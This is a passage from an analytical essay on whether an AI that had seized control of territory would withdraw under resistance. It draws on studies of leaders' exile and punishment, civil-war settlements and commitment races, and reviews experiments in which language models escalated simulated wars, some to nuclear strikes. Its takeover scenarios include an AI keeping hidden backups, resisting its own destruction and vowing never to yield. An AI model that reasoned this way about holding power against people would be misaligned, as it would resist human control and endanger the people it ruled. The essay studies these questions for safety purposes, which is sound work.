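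Goemans and Fey's example is Germany in the winter of 1916–17. German leaders had become pessimistic about winning. They were unwilling to share power with the working class, so they believed they had to reward it with conquered land and payments from the enemy. They believed a peace without these gains could bring down the monarchy. Britain's terms included full reparation and an end to the power of the Prussian military. On 9 January 1917, Germany decided to let its submarines sink ships without restriction, knowing this would probably bring the United States into the war.

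The gamble failed, as the United States entered the war in April 1917 and Germany lost the following year. The Kaiser fled to the Netherlands, which refused to hand him over for trial, and he lived there until his death in 1941. So a leader's fear of what will happen to him after defeat can affect a war even if it never happens.

Germany adopted a riskier strategy rather than just holding its positions, and a desperate AI without a safe exit might likewise use a weapon it would otherwise have avoided. But Goemans and Fey chose this case to illustrate their model, and a single case can't show how common this behaviour is.

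### Which leaders fight on

*Fighting for Survival* (Goemans, 2000) compares regimes more broadly, covering democracies, dictatorships and the mixed regimes in between. It distinguishes leaders who stayed in power after a war, those who only lost power, and those who also suffered exile, imprisonment or death. Only the leaders of mixed regimes were likely to be punished in these additional ways after a moderate defeat as well as after a disastrous one. As the gambling argument predicts, wars that mixed regimes were losing lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides.

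Goemans (2000) concludes in *War and Punishment* that both democracies and full dictatorships prefer to leave a losing war. A dictator can often suppress discontent after a moderate defeat, and a democratic leader who loses a war usually just loses office. But the leader of a mixed regime has enemies strong enough to take revenge and too few means of suppressing them.

An undivided AI looks more like the dictator, since it could give up a region without internal rivals taking revenge. But mixed regimes may instead fight longer wars because they contain more factions that can veto a peace. If so, we can infer little about an undivided AI from the finding.

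Prorok's study of civil wars comes closer to testing the fear of punishment itself. It uses a random global sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010 and covers rebel leaders and heads of government. Leaders who bore responsibility for the war were less likely to end it or make concessions, and their wars were more likely to end in an extreme outcome. They were also more likely than other leaders to be punished if the war went badly.

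Some leaders can find a safe exit by blaming somebody else. Quiroz Flores and colleagues found that replacing the foreign minister shortened interstate wars that ended in defeat, though they did not test whether the leader then suffered less. An AI could hardly use this method, because people would have no reason to think that deleting one copy of it made the others less dangerous.

Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, distinguish how much a concession affects a leader's chance of staying in office from what happens to leaders who lose office. Either might make a leader refuse to concede. Suppose again that power is worth 100, retirement 30 and death 0. If a concession raises the chance of losing office by 20 percentage points, the leader's expected loss is 14 if retirement follows and 20 if death does. If it raises that chance by only 5 points, the expected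 loss is at most 5.

Debs and Goemans report that the theory correctly predicts which types of non-democratic regime get into wars. This is indirect evidence about withdrawal, because getting into a war is a different decision from ending one. Still, the theory suggests that an AI that was certain to be destroyed if it lost control might make concessions that barely affected its chance of keeping control.

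### When exile stopped being safe

Studies of regimes compare countries that differ in many ways. A better test would remove the safe exit for some rulers but not others. Something close to this happened in October 1998, when British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, in London.

Until then, rulers in trouble could go into exile, which Krcmaric (2018) calls a "golden parachute" in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti went to the French Riviera, and Idi Amin of Uganda settled in a villa in Saudi Arabia. Pinochet was the first leader to be arrested abroad for international crimes. In *The Price of Justice*, Krcmaric treats the arrest as a shock that changed what other leaders expected to happen to them abroad.

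The shock should have mattered mainly to leaders who had presided over atrocities, whom Krcmaric calls culpable. (Croco uses the same word for responsibility for a war.) In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Krcmaric (2018) found that culpable and other leaders used to go into exile at almost identical rates, but that culpable leaders are now about six times less likely to do so. In *The Justice Dilemma*, a doctoral dissertation, Krcmaric (2015) found that civil conflicts under culpable leaders lasted no longer than others before 1998 but significantly longer afterward.

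This is probably the best evidence that closing an exit prolongs fighting. The comparison with other leaders helps rule out general trends, such as the end of the Cold War, which should have affected both groups. But few rulers flee abroad in any period, so the sixfold difference is based on a fairly small number of departures. Some culpable leaders may also have stayed because no country would take them, although that is a closed exit too.

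A less obvious weakness is that the leaders who have committed mass atrocities since 1998 may be unusual. Krcmaric also found that leaders have been about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities since then, and attributes this to their wanting to keep exile as an option. If so, some of those who committed atrocities anyway may never have intended to leave, and would have fought to the end even if exile had still been safe.

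Together, the two findings describe a dilemma that people would also face with AI. A firm policy of destroying any AI that seized control might discourage some AIs from trying, but it would leave one that had already succeeded with less reason to give up control. *The Justice Dilemma*, a later book by Krcmaric, compares Amin's choice with that of Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Gaddafi stayed in Libya as the rebels closed in, and they killed him that October.

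How people treated the first AI to give up control could influence every later AI. Britain arrested Pinochet but let him go home after about 17 months without trying him for his crimes. Even so, his arrest seems to have changed the calculations of rulers with no connection to Chile. If people promised an AI safety and deleted it as soon as it withdrew, other AIs would have even clearer evidence of what to expect.

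### Civil wars and outside protection

Defeated rulers who are executed are often killed by their own people, who took no part in the peace talks and promised nothing. An AI would mainly fear the people it was negotiating with. Civil wars are a better parallel in this respect, because each side fears what the other will do to it once it gives up its own weapons.

Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, asks why civil wars rarely end in agreement. Between 1940 and 1990, 55 per cent of interstate wars ended through negotiation, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. States that make peace can keep their armies and withdraw behind their borders. The two sides in a civil war usually have to merge or disband their forces, which leaves them vulnerable when no neutral police force or trusted government can protect them. This is a version of the commitment problem that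 makes retreat dangerous for an AI.

Walter examined 41 civil wars, each with at least a thousand battle deaths a year, and counted a settlement as successful only if it lasted at least five years. In six of the wars, an outside power guaranteed both sides' safety while they carried out the agreement, and all six ended in a successful settlement. Only two of the other 35 did.

That comparison overstates the support for the theory, because in most of the 35 wars the two sides never held serious talks. Formal negotiations took place in 17 of the 41 wars. Of these, all six with a guarantee ended in a lasting settlement, compared with two of the 11 without one. If guarantees made no difference, the chance of all six being among the eight successes would be about 1 in 440. The talks that failed had often made substantial progress, since 16 of the 17 negotiations produced at least a ceasefire agreement.

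The two settlements without a guarantee were in Colombia in 1958 and in Yemen in 1970, three years after Nasser's troops left. Walter argues that both settlements support the theory, because neither side in those wars had an organised army of its own to disband. The Yemeni royalists, for instance, had to bargain with tribal leaders for fighters before each large operation.

Walter also found that costs help explain settlement. Longer wars, deadlier wars and stalemates were somewhat more likely to end in agreement. The correlations were between 0.33 and 0.38, compared with 0.84 for guarantees, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Only 5 of the 14 long wars settled. This suggests that raising the cost of control may do less to make an AI give it up than the simple stopping rule implies, unless something also protects the AI afterwards.

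The settlement in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, shows how much both sides cared about having a way to escape. Robert Mugabe, one of the guerrilla leaders, said he would rather control the army than have a majority in parliament. The guerrillas gathered to disarm at sites often near the borders with Zambia and Mozambique, so they could flee if the Rhodesian army attacked. White Rhodesians could keep British citizenship, which gave them somewhere to go. Even so, the guerrillas signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops.

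There is good reason to doubt that guarantees work as well as six successes in six cases suggests. Outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that would have held anyway. One of the six cases is Lebanon in 1976, where some 30,000 Syrian troops were the guarantors, but most historians think the civil war continued until 1990. Walter acknowledges that intervention on this scale makes it hard to tell a negotiated settlement from an imposed one.

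Later experience is also less encouraging. Rwanda's government and rebels signed a peace agreement in August 1993, and about 2,500 United Nations troops came to oversee it. When the genocide began the following April, the United Nations withdrew most of them. Walter's theory can explain this, because it requires the guarantor to have its own interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish whoever breaks the agreement, and some way to show that it is serious. But a guarantee isn't much use to a side deciding whether to disarm if people can judge only afterwards whether it was serious.

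In her later book *Committing to Peace*, Walter adds that the two sides need a guaranteed share of power in the first government after the war. Her 1997 article had already found that weaker outside guarantees could be enough when each side kept some strength of its own. In Sudan in 1972, the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie offered little more than a personal promise, but southerners got a regional government and half the places in the army's southern command. This supports leaving a misaligned AI some defences and relying less on an outside protector.

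Walter's theory also implies that partition should work well, because both sides can keep their armies. Yet only one of the seven separatist wars, Sudan's, ended in a settlement, and that settlement kept the country together. Governments may resist partition because they fear encouraging other regions to break away. An AI that wanted its own enclave could meet the same resistance, even if the enclave would make both sides safer.

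### What carries over to an AI

Copies and backups seem to make an AI less desperate than a ruler with one life, but they may do little to stop it from gambling on a fight. Suppose victory is worth 100 to an AI, fighting to the finish gives it a 10 per cent chance of winning, and people will destroy it if it settles or loses. Settling is worth 0 and fighting is worth 10, as for the ruler. Suppose the AI also has a hidden backup, whose survival is worth 5 to it if it is destroyed. Settling is then worth 5 and fighting is worth 14.5, so the advantage of fighting falls only from 10 to 9.5.

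A backup would make a large difference only if people treated it better after a settlement than after a total defeat. For example, they might revive a stored copy of an AI that had settled but erase every copy of one that had fought to the end. Fighting would then be worth 10 again, so the AI would settle if it valued revival at more than 10 and was sure that people would keep their word.

Indifference to its own survival could have a larger effect. The AI that wants to protect coral reefs expects an outcome worth 40 if people are left in charge, whether it settles or loses. Victory would add only 60 to that, so a 10 per cent chance of victory is worth 6. The AI would stop if the fighting was likely to damage the reefs by more than 6. Like a doomed ruler who keeps sending other people to die, an AI that expected to lose everything it valued would have no such reason to stop, because the fighting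 could only destroy things it was about to lose anyway.

An expected-value maximizer might also accept more risk than people do when they disarm. Walter argues that a plan with a 95 per cent chance of safety can seem good enough in theory and still be unacceptable to the people whose lives depend on it. By contrast, the AI that was promised a share of 0.6 needed only to believe that people were about 83 per cent likely to keep their word. The fear that keeps human groups from disarming could therefore be weaker in an AI, if people could offer it reasonably good odds.

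Those odds would be hard to offer without a protector. Britain could protect both sides in Zimbabwe because it was outside the conflict and stronger than either of them. If an AI had taken over a single country, other governments might play a similar role, though they would probably sympathise with the people it had ruled. If it had fought most of the world's governments, any power strong enough to punish it for breaking the deal would probably be one of its enemies. A power that could protect it from all of them might be as dangerous to people as the AI itself.

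The protection would also have to last much longer than it did in Walter's cases. Commonwealth troops left Zimbabwe within months, and from 1983 Mugabe's army killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, the base of a rival guerrilla movement that had also signed the agreement. Haile Selassie lost his throne two years after making his promise to the Sudanese rebels. Sudan's president, who had signed the 1972 agreement, dissolved the southern regional government in 1983, and the war resumed. Both agreements count as successes under Walter's five-year test, but an AI that cared about the distant future would probably want guaranteed protection for as long as people could destroy it.

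## Would a rational AI adopt a policy of never yielding?

Under the stopping rule, an AI compares staying with leaving at the start of each period and picks whichever is better. If people knew that it would leave once its losses from resistance exceeded 7.1 a period, they would know how much resistance was enough to make it leave. If they expected it to stay no matter how much they resisted, they might never start. An AI could therefore do better by choosing a policy in advance and sticking to it, even in periods when another choice would be better.

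### One ruler and ten regions

Economists know this problem from *The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978), which describes a chain with branches in many towns, each with one possible local competitor. When a competitor opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both.

An AI that ruled ten regions, each deciding in turn whether to revolt, would be in a similar position. Suppose each region that doesn't revolt is worth 2 to the AI. If a region revolts and the AI lets it go, the region gains 0.5 and the AI gets nothing. If the AI crushes the revolt, the region loses 0.5 and the AI loses 1.

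Selten argued that punishing one challenger can't deter the next if everyone is rational and fully informed. By his reasoning, the AI would not crush even the first revolt, though doing so seems like a useful warning to the other nine regions. When the tenth region revolts, there is nobody left to warn, so the AI lets it go. The ninth region can foresee this and knows that crushing its own revolt would not deter the tenth, so it revolts too, and the AI lets it go. The same reasoning applies to each earlier region, so all ten revolt and the AI loses them all.

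Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that a small doubt about the ruler reverses this result. Suppose the regions think there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI is a fighter, meaning that it gains from crushing revolts and always does so. An ordinary AI can then benefit from imitating a fighter, because letting one region go would reveal that it isn't one and encourage the others to revolt.

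In Kreps and Wilson's solution, a region stays quiet if the chance that the AI is a fighter is greater than (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of regions yet to decide, including that one. A 10 per cent chance is more than 1/16 but less than 1/8, so regions stay quiet as long as at least four have yet to decide. The first seven therefore never revolt, and the AI collects 14 from them.

The eighth region does revolt. An ordinary AI crushes it one time in three, so the overall chance of being crushed is 40 per cent, low enough to make revolt worthwhile. If the AI does crush it, the ninth region raises its estimate that the AI is a fighter to 25 per cent, and is then indifferent between revolting and staying quiet. Even if the regions began by giving only a one in a thousand chance that the AI was a fighter, about the first 90 would stay quiet if it ruled a hundred.

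Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, derive a similar pattern from a different doubt, the challengers' suspicion that the ruler may be following a simple rule such as always fighting. People might easily suspect this of an AI whose training had rewarded persistence. Selten's argument also requires everyone to know that everyone else is sure the ruler would rather yield. Even if each region privately knew that the AI was ordinary, uncertainty about what the other regions knew might still lead the AI to fight early revolts.

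The stopping rule can include reputation, as it did with Caetano's fear of encouraging Portugal's other colonies. If letting one region go would make six others stop obeying the AI, and their obedience is worth 12 in total, an exit value of 20 would fall to 8 and the break-even cost would rise from 7.1 to about 8.8. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more to a ruler that will use it often and cares about the future. A ruler with no regions left has no use for a reputation, so reputation is a better reason for refusing to give up one region of ten than for refusing to give up all ten at once.

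The result that seven regions stay quiet also assumes the AI knows that they gain from revolt only if the AI is likely to yield. Kreps and Wilson consider a ruler that repeatedly faces one opponent, who may also be the kind that always fights. Both sides then have a reputation to protect, and the result closely resembles a war of attrition. A united resistance movement might therefore remove much of the AI's advantage.

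### Whether governments fight to warn others

Governments that face several separatist movements have a similar reason to fight the first. Walter (2006) tested this idea in *Building Reputation*, using data on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. Governments were significantly less likely to make concessions to one movement when the country had many ethnic groups and when the land that others might later claim was valuable. Governments that refused the first challenger were also less likely to face a second or third.

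The finding about the number of ethnic groups has not held up well. *SDM* (Sambanis, Germann and Schädel, 2018) identified 464 self-determination movements between 1945 and 2012, compared with 86 in Walter's analysis. Among the 51 movements that both covered, Walter recorded no concession in 59 per cent of cases, but Sambanis and colleagues found none in only 4 per cent, or 16 per cent on a stricter definition of concession. Walter recorded no concession to the Nagas in India, for example, although they got their own state in 1963. When Sambanis and colleagues tested the theory on a random sample of about a hundred movements, governments with more ethnic groups were no less willing to make concessions.

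Sambanis and colleagues think reputation might still matter under narrower conditions. Crushing a weak movement may not frighten a strong one, and it uses up strength that the government may need later. *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman 2004) develops the second point. Suppose an AI has 10 units of force, holding a farming province would use up 8, and deterring an attack on its data centres takes 5. If it fights for the province, it will have only 2 units left, too few to deter the attack. Letting the province go therefore protects the data centres, and onlookers who understand this won't see it as weakness.

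How a government makes concessions may affect later rebellions more than whether it makes them. In *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, Bormann and Savun studied ethnic groups in 120 states between 1946 and 2013. Territorial concessions were followed by more rebellions only if the government had made them after fighting. The groups that then rebelled were those with neither autonomy nor a share of central power. In India in the 1950s, Nehru's government made concessions to largely peaceful language movements, which led to similar demands elsewhere but no organised armed conflict. After Indira Gandhi began negotiating with extremists in the late 1960s, violent movements spread across the north-east.

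An AI that worried about its reputation would therefore have a reason to yield early, before others could take its yielding as evidence that violence works. Once it had fought for a region and lost it, it might be right to fear more revolts, because everyone else it ruled would probably have neither autonomy nor a share of power.

### Carrying out a plan because it was the plan

Some philosophers think an agent can have reason to carry out a costly plan even if doing so can no longer influence anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the problem behind this view, which is that a series of choices can serve someone badly even though each seemed sensible at the time.

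In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) distinguishes several ways of dealing with such problems. Myopic choosers do whatever looks best now without asking whether they will later want to change course. Sophisticated choosers predict what they will want later and adopt only plans they expect to carry out. Resolute choosers adopt the best plan and carry it out, even if they would otherwise have come to prefer something else.

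Suppose there is a single region with the same payoffs as before, and no other regions are watching. A sophisticated AI foresees that it would let the region go, so it cannot credibly threaten to crush a revolt. The region revolts and the AI gets nothing. A resolute AI plans to crush any revolt and would follow through. If the region knows this and stays quiet, the AI gets 2. If the region revolts anyway, the AI loses 1. The plan is therefore worth adopting if it has more than a one in three chance of keeping the region quiet.

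Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has already failed. David Gauthier defended doing so in 1984, but by 1994 he defended keeping promises and not carrying out failed threats. Someone who keeps a promise after the other side has kept theirs is usually still better off than if neither had promised anything, but someone who carries out a failed threat would have done better never to make it. It would be good for people if an AI accepted Gauthier's later view, because it could keep a promise not to return but wouldn't hold on to a region just because it had sworn to.

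Updateless decision theory, which some AI safety researchers have studied as a way for AI systems to make decisions, goes further than resolute choice. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned what situation it was in, even if it never made a plan. Such an AI might crush a revolt at a loss of 1 because crushing revolts looked like the best policy before anyone knew whether the region would revolt. But the best policy might still be to give up control in some situations.

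### Threats, and costs that would come anyway

Suppose a group threatens the AI with sabotage unless it leaves. The sabotage would reduce the AI's payoff by 8 a period. It is dangerous for the group, and its only benefit to them is the pressure it puts on the AI. In the example with an exit value of 20, staying is worth about 69 to the AI without sabotage and about 14 with it. Once the sabotage has begun, an AI that judged each period separately would leave.

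An AI with a policy of refusing to yield might never face the sabotage, because a group that knew about the policy would gain nothing by starting it. Refusing is better for the AI unless the group is more than about 89 per cent likely to go ahead anyway.

Now suppose the damage comes from farmers who divert the AI's electricity because they need it to pump water. The AI again loses 8 a period, but the farmers aren't trying to influence it and would divert the electricity whatever its policy was, so refusing to respond gains it nothing. It gets 14 if it stays and 20 if it leaves, so it should leave, even if it is updateless.

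Both groups do the same damage, but only the saboteurs would stop if they were certain that the AI would never yield. An AI with a policy against giving in to threats could therefore still respond to damage done by people who resist for reasons other than making it yield.

Most resistance is only partly an attempt to win concessions. The FLN fought to make France leave Algeria, so a large part of its campaign was meant to extract a concession. But French ministers insisted from 1954 that Algeria was part of France, and the war still went on for more than seven years. Their declared policy of never yielding did not end the resistance, though the FLN may not have believed it.

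An AI would have to work out from people's behaviour which kind of resistance it faced. Suppose it starts by thinking that they are equally likely to be bluffers, who have a 30 per cent chance of giving up in each period that it refuses to yield, or people who will never stop resisting. If they are still resisting after ten periods, the chance that they will never stop has risen to 97 per cent.

If the AI's policy were to leave after ten periods, bluffers could try to hold out that long, but they might not find it worthwhile. If they lose 3 a period by resisting and gain 25 when the AI leaves, ten periods of resistance would lose them 30, more than they would gain. Only people with other reasons to resist would last that long. An AI could therefore avoid giving in to bluffers and still leave eventually, although people would suffer through a long stretch of resistance first.

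People might also adopt a policy of refusing threats. If an AI seized their power grid and offered to restore the supply if they stopped resisting, they would see the offer as extortion. Each side could then see its own demands as reasonable and the other's as threats to refuse.

### Races to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences are both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Such agents have a strong incentive to commit first. For example, in the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other can then avoid a crash only by swerving.

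Which side commits first, in this sense, depends on what each side knows, not strictly on when each commits. A side that learns of the other's commitment before making its own will give way. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, neither can give way.

Suppose an AI and the people it rules are fighting over something worth 100. If neither side commits to never yielding, they split it equally. If only one commits, it gets everything. If both commit, they go to war and each loses 100. Committing is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is less than one-third likely to have committed. If both sides believe this, both commit and each loses 100.

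Two sides that only want to protect themselves from bullying can also end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AIs that each modify themselves to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. They use slightly different standards of fairness, and when they meet many years later they go to war.

The two standards in Kokotajlo's example are well-known solutions to bargaining problems, and they can differ a lot. Suppose an AI values territory in proportion to its size, people have no use for more than half of it, and both get nothing if they fight. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which gives people half the territory. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, which gives people a third. If people had committed to accepting no less than half and the AI to giving no more than a third, they would fight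 even though both standards are respectable.

Humans adopt policies of never yielding less often than the theory might suggest, partly because they find it hard to bind themselves. Kokotajlo points out that an AI could bind itself by altering its own code. He also expects reputation to restrain an AI less if it doesn't believe other powerful agents would bully it for showing weakness. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks they deserve much more attention because the stakes are high.

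Greater openness would not completely solve the problem. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series written with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, Clifton notes that agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to, however good they are at revealing information. More credible commitments could even make things worse by encouraging agents to make more threats.

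Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept a settlement they don't like. An AI with this preference would behave as if it had committed to never yielding, even though it never chose to make that commitment. Clifton considers the extreme version unlikely, but milder versions could still reduce the range of settlements an AI would accept.

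### The price of ignoring evidence

An agent that commits early does so while it still knows little. Suppose an AI with an exit value of 20 is losing 7 a period and thinks that the resistance has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each period. Staying is worth about 20.7, slightly more than leaving, so the AI seems to lose nothing by vowing never to leave. If it later learns that the chance is only 5 per cent, staying is worth minus 20.5, and the vow leaves it 40.5 worse off than leaving would.

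The vow could still be worth making if it might end the resistance at once, which would be worth 100. People who ignored it would probably be the most determined, so suppose their resistance has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing. The vow would then need slightly more than a one in three chance of working immediately to be worth making. For that, people would have to hear about it and believe it, even though they can't read the AI's intentions from its code. If nobody believed it, the AI would be bound by the vow and gain nothing from it.

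Kokotajlo argues that even a clever AI might commit to never yielding before it was wise enough to see the danger, because the pressure to be first pushes agents to commit earlier than they otherwise would. This is a fair worry about two AIs that can inspect each other, but it applies less well to an occupation, where the AI gains less by hurrying because people can't verify its commitment.

Conditional commitments could avoid some of the danger. Clifton suggests layered commitments, in which two agents agree in advance to try a second way of bargaining if their first commitments clash, and then a third. Another proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it responds to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulate clouds, just as it responds to threats against what its designers really value. If someone carried out the harmless threat, nobody would be much worse off.

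An agent can also commit to part of a policy and decide the rest when it knows more. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives the example of handing later decisions to a successor trained to reason in a particular way. An agent that isn't ready to commit might stop listening to the other side's commitments, to show that those commitments can't influence it. This is risky because the other side might do the same.

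Punishments can also be graded, so that a small disagreement does limited damage. A reader's comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two sides that each demand 51 per cent of a resource. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, only three points less than an even split. But under the same rule, two sides that each demanded 60 per cent would keep only 20, and two that each demanded more than two-thirds would keep nothing.

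*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent AI could resist influence just by not simulating the other side until after making its own commitment. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution might prevent disaster when the two sides' demands overlap slightly.

Most of these schemes require each side to verify the other's commitments, which people under occupation could not do. A policy of ignoring threats but responding to unavoidable costs would require much less of them. The farmers in the example don't need to know about the policy or trust the AI to keep to it, because they would divert the electricity anyway.

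## Do current AI systems cut their losses?

An AI that follows the stopping rule compares staying with leaving and ignores what it has already lost. No AI yet holds territory it could give up, but researchers have put language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT, into simulated wars, investments and contests of endurance. The results are mixed. In one set of simulated nuclear crises, the models never chose to concede anything, but in an investment task, a model working alone put most of its new money outside the failing division.

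### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose one of 30 actions without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Eight were concessions, such as a symbolic gesture of restraint, a ceasefire proposal or a withdrawal of 50 kilometres.

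No model chose any of the eight, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of actions. After one side took a nuclear step, which could be anything from a warning to an attack, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

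This is only weak evidence against the idea that an AI would withdraw once resistance made staying a net loss, because the rules gave the models little reason to withdraw. Each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. A side won by getting five points ahead, or by being ahead when time ran out. Conceding would therefore usually lose ground, and surrendering would lose the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the destruction did not count against the winner. Under the stopping rule, an expected-value maximizer that cared only about winning would rarely have conceded either, because it had little to lose by staying and almost nothing to gain by leaving.

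The scenarios also discouraged retreat. In one, Payne told the models that backing down would make allies defect. In another, he told them that the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and in a third, that defeat would mean prison or execution for the leadership. Each model also received a profile of the leader it was playing. One leader worried about looking weak, and the other had staked his reputation on challenging the international order. The models were therefore playing leaders who had audiences to impress and, in some scenarios, no safe life after defeat. Human leaders tend to fight on under those conditions. In one game Claude escalated sharply, reasoning that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve".

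The finding that no model conceded is also slightly misleading. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often saw that it was losing and still chose restraint to avoid a nuclear war. It lost all four of those games against other models. It never picked an option labelled as a concession, but it did let territory go when keeping it would have meant a more dangerous fight.

Deadlines changed this. Four of the seven scenarios ended after 12 to 20 turns, and in those GPT-5.2 won six games out of eight. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 per cent of its games without one. In a winner-takes-all contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. A ruler who expects to lose everything by settling has the same reason to gamble.

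Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other features of the scenarios, because the scenarios with deadlines included those about annihilation and the overthrow of the government. Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect better. In each round of these games, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Every game lasted at most ten rounds. When the agents didn't know about this limit, 65 per cent of games ended in war. When Chupilkin told them about it, every game did.

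In these games, restraint broke down when the last round was known, as it can in a staged withdrawal. With no known end date, letting the agents exchange public messages cut the share of wars to 42.5 per cent. The agents had nothing to withdraw from, so these games provide little evidence about withdrawal, but they do suggest that the deadlines caused some of the aggression in Payne's games.

Models look more restrained when they answer one question at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked each to recommend one of three options: no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation 58 per cent of the time, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Some versions of the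 scenarios also said that the state's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions increased the share of answers recommending nuclear threats or strikes by at most 8.3 percentage points.

So alarming language alone probably doesn't explain why Payne's models never conceded. The scoring rules and the repeated turns may have mattered more. But none of the five options in these scenarios was a concession, and declining to escalate is easier than giving up something already held.

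### Failing investments

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran 6,500 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini. They adapted a 1970s experiment in which people kept putting money into a failing part of a company, especially if they had chosen it themselves.

The model played a finance executive who first gave $10 million to one of two divisions. It then received that division's results for the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. On average, it gave the first division $14.41 million if the results were good and $4.65 million if they were bad.

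In other trials, a predecessor had made the first investment, and the model gave the failing division slightly more, $5.18 million. So the model gave a little less when the failed investment was its own, whereas political leaders who bear responsibility for a war tend to prolong it. In a second study, the model advised another executive, and in 500 trials it never supported putting more money into a failing division.

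This is fairly good evidence that a model can cut its losses, although the failing division still received almost a quarter of the new money. That might have been sensible if the division had a chance of recovering, but the experiment had no correct answer to compare that share with.

The result changed when two instances of the model had to decide together, exchanging three rounds of messages before each decision. They escalated their commitment to the original investment in 46.2 per cent of trials when one was in charge and the other only advised, and in 99.2 per cent when they were equals.

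This is some evidence against the claim that many copies of one AI would weigh costs and benefits as a single agent. The two peers were the same model working on the same task, and neither could overrule the other, yet they persisted far more than the model did alone. Having the same goals may not be enough to make copies act as one if they decide by discussion. An AI that ran thousands of copies could let one of them decide, but even the pairs with one instance in charge escalated almost half the time. The study covered only 500 trials of one model, so other models might behave differently.

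Barkett and colleagues also asked the model to play a vice-president who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. The character owned stock options tied to the division, feared losing his job, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division an average of 68.95 per cent of a $50 million budget, or about $34 million.

The researchers count this as escalation of commitment, but some of it could be self-interest. An executive whose savings depend on a division may gain by funding it even if the company loses, just as a ruler may gain by continuing a war that the country should end. A unitary AI would not have this conflict of interest, because the campaign would be its own. The prompt also combined all the pressures, so nobody can tell which of them changed the model's choice.

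Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B for a sunk-cost effect. Bose asked it whether to continue various projects, with and without a sentence about money already spent. The twelve test conditions varied the model's personality, whether the project was a textbook example or an invented one, and whether the prompt named the experiment. Mentioning past spending made no difference under nine conditions and a difference of less than 2 percentage points under the other three. In people, it raises the share who continue by about 35 points.

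However, the prompts also stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so Bose had already made the comparison that the stopping rule requires. The model only had to act on it. An AI holding a power grid against resistance would have to estimate its prospects itself, without being told that leaving was the better choice.

*CogBias* (2026) cites less favourable results from a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues, in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even though stopping had the higher expected value. Newer models may be better at ignoring sunk costs, or the earlier prompts may have made the right answer less obvious.

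### Persistence without a threatened leader

Models can also persist too long without being prompted to play a desperate executive or president. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game that psychologists developed to study why people stick with goals they should abandon. Players accept offers that add animals to a fishing net, and try to fill as many nets as they can. GPT-5 abandoned goals less readily than people did, so it filled fewer nets. Once it had switched, it chose the best alternative as efficiently as people did. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as persistent as people, and other models varied widely.

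GPT-5's persistence is harder to justify than that in Payne's games, because GPT-5 faced no threats, could have switched safely, and did worse by the game's measure of success.

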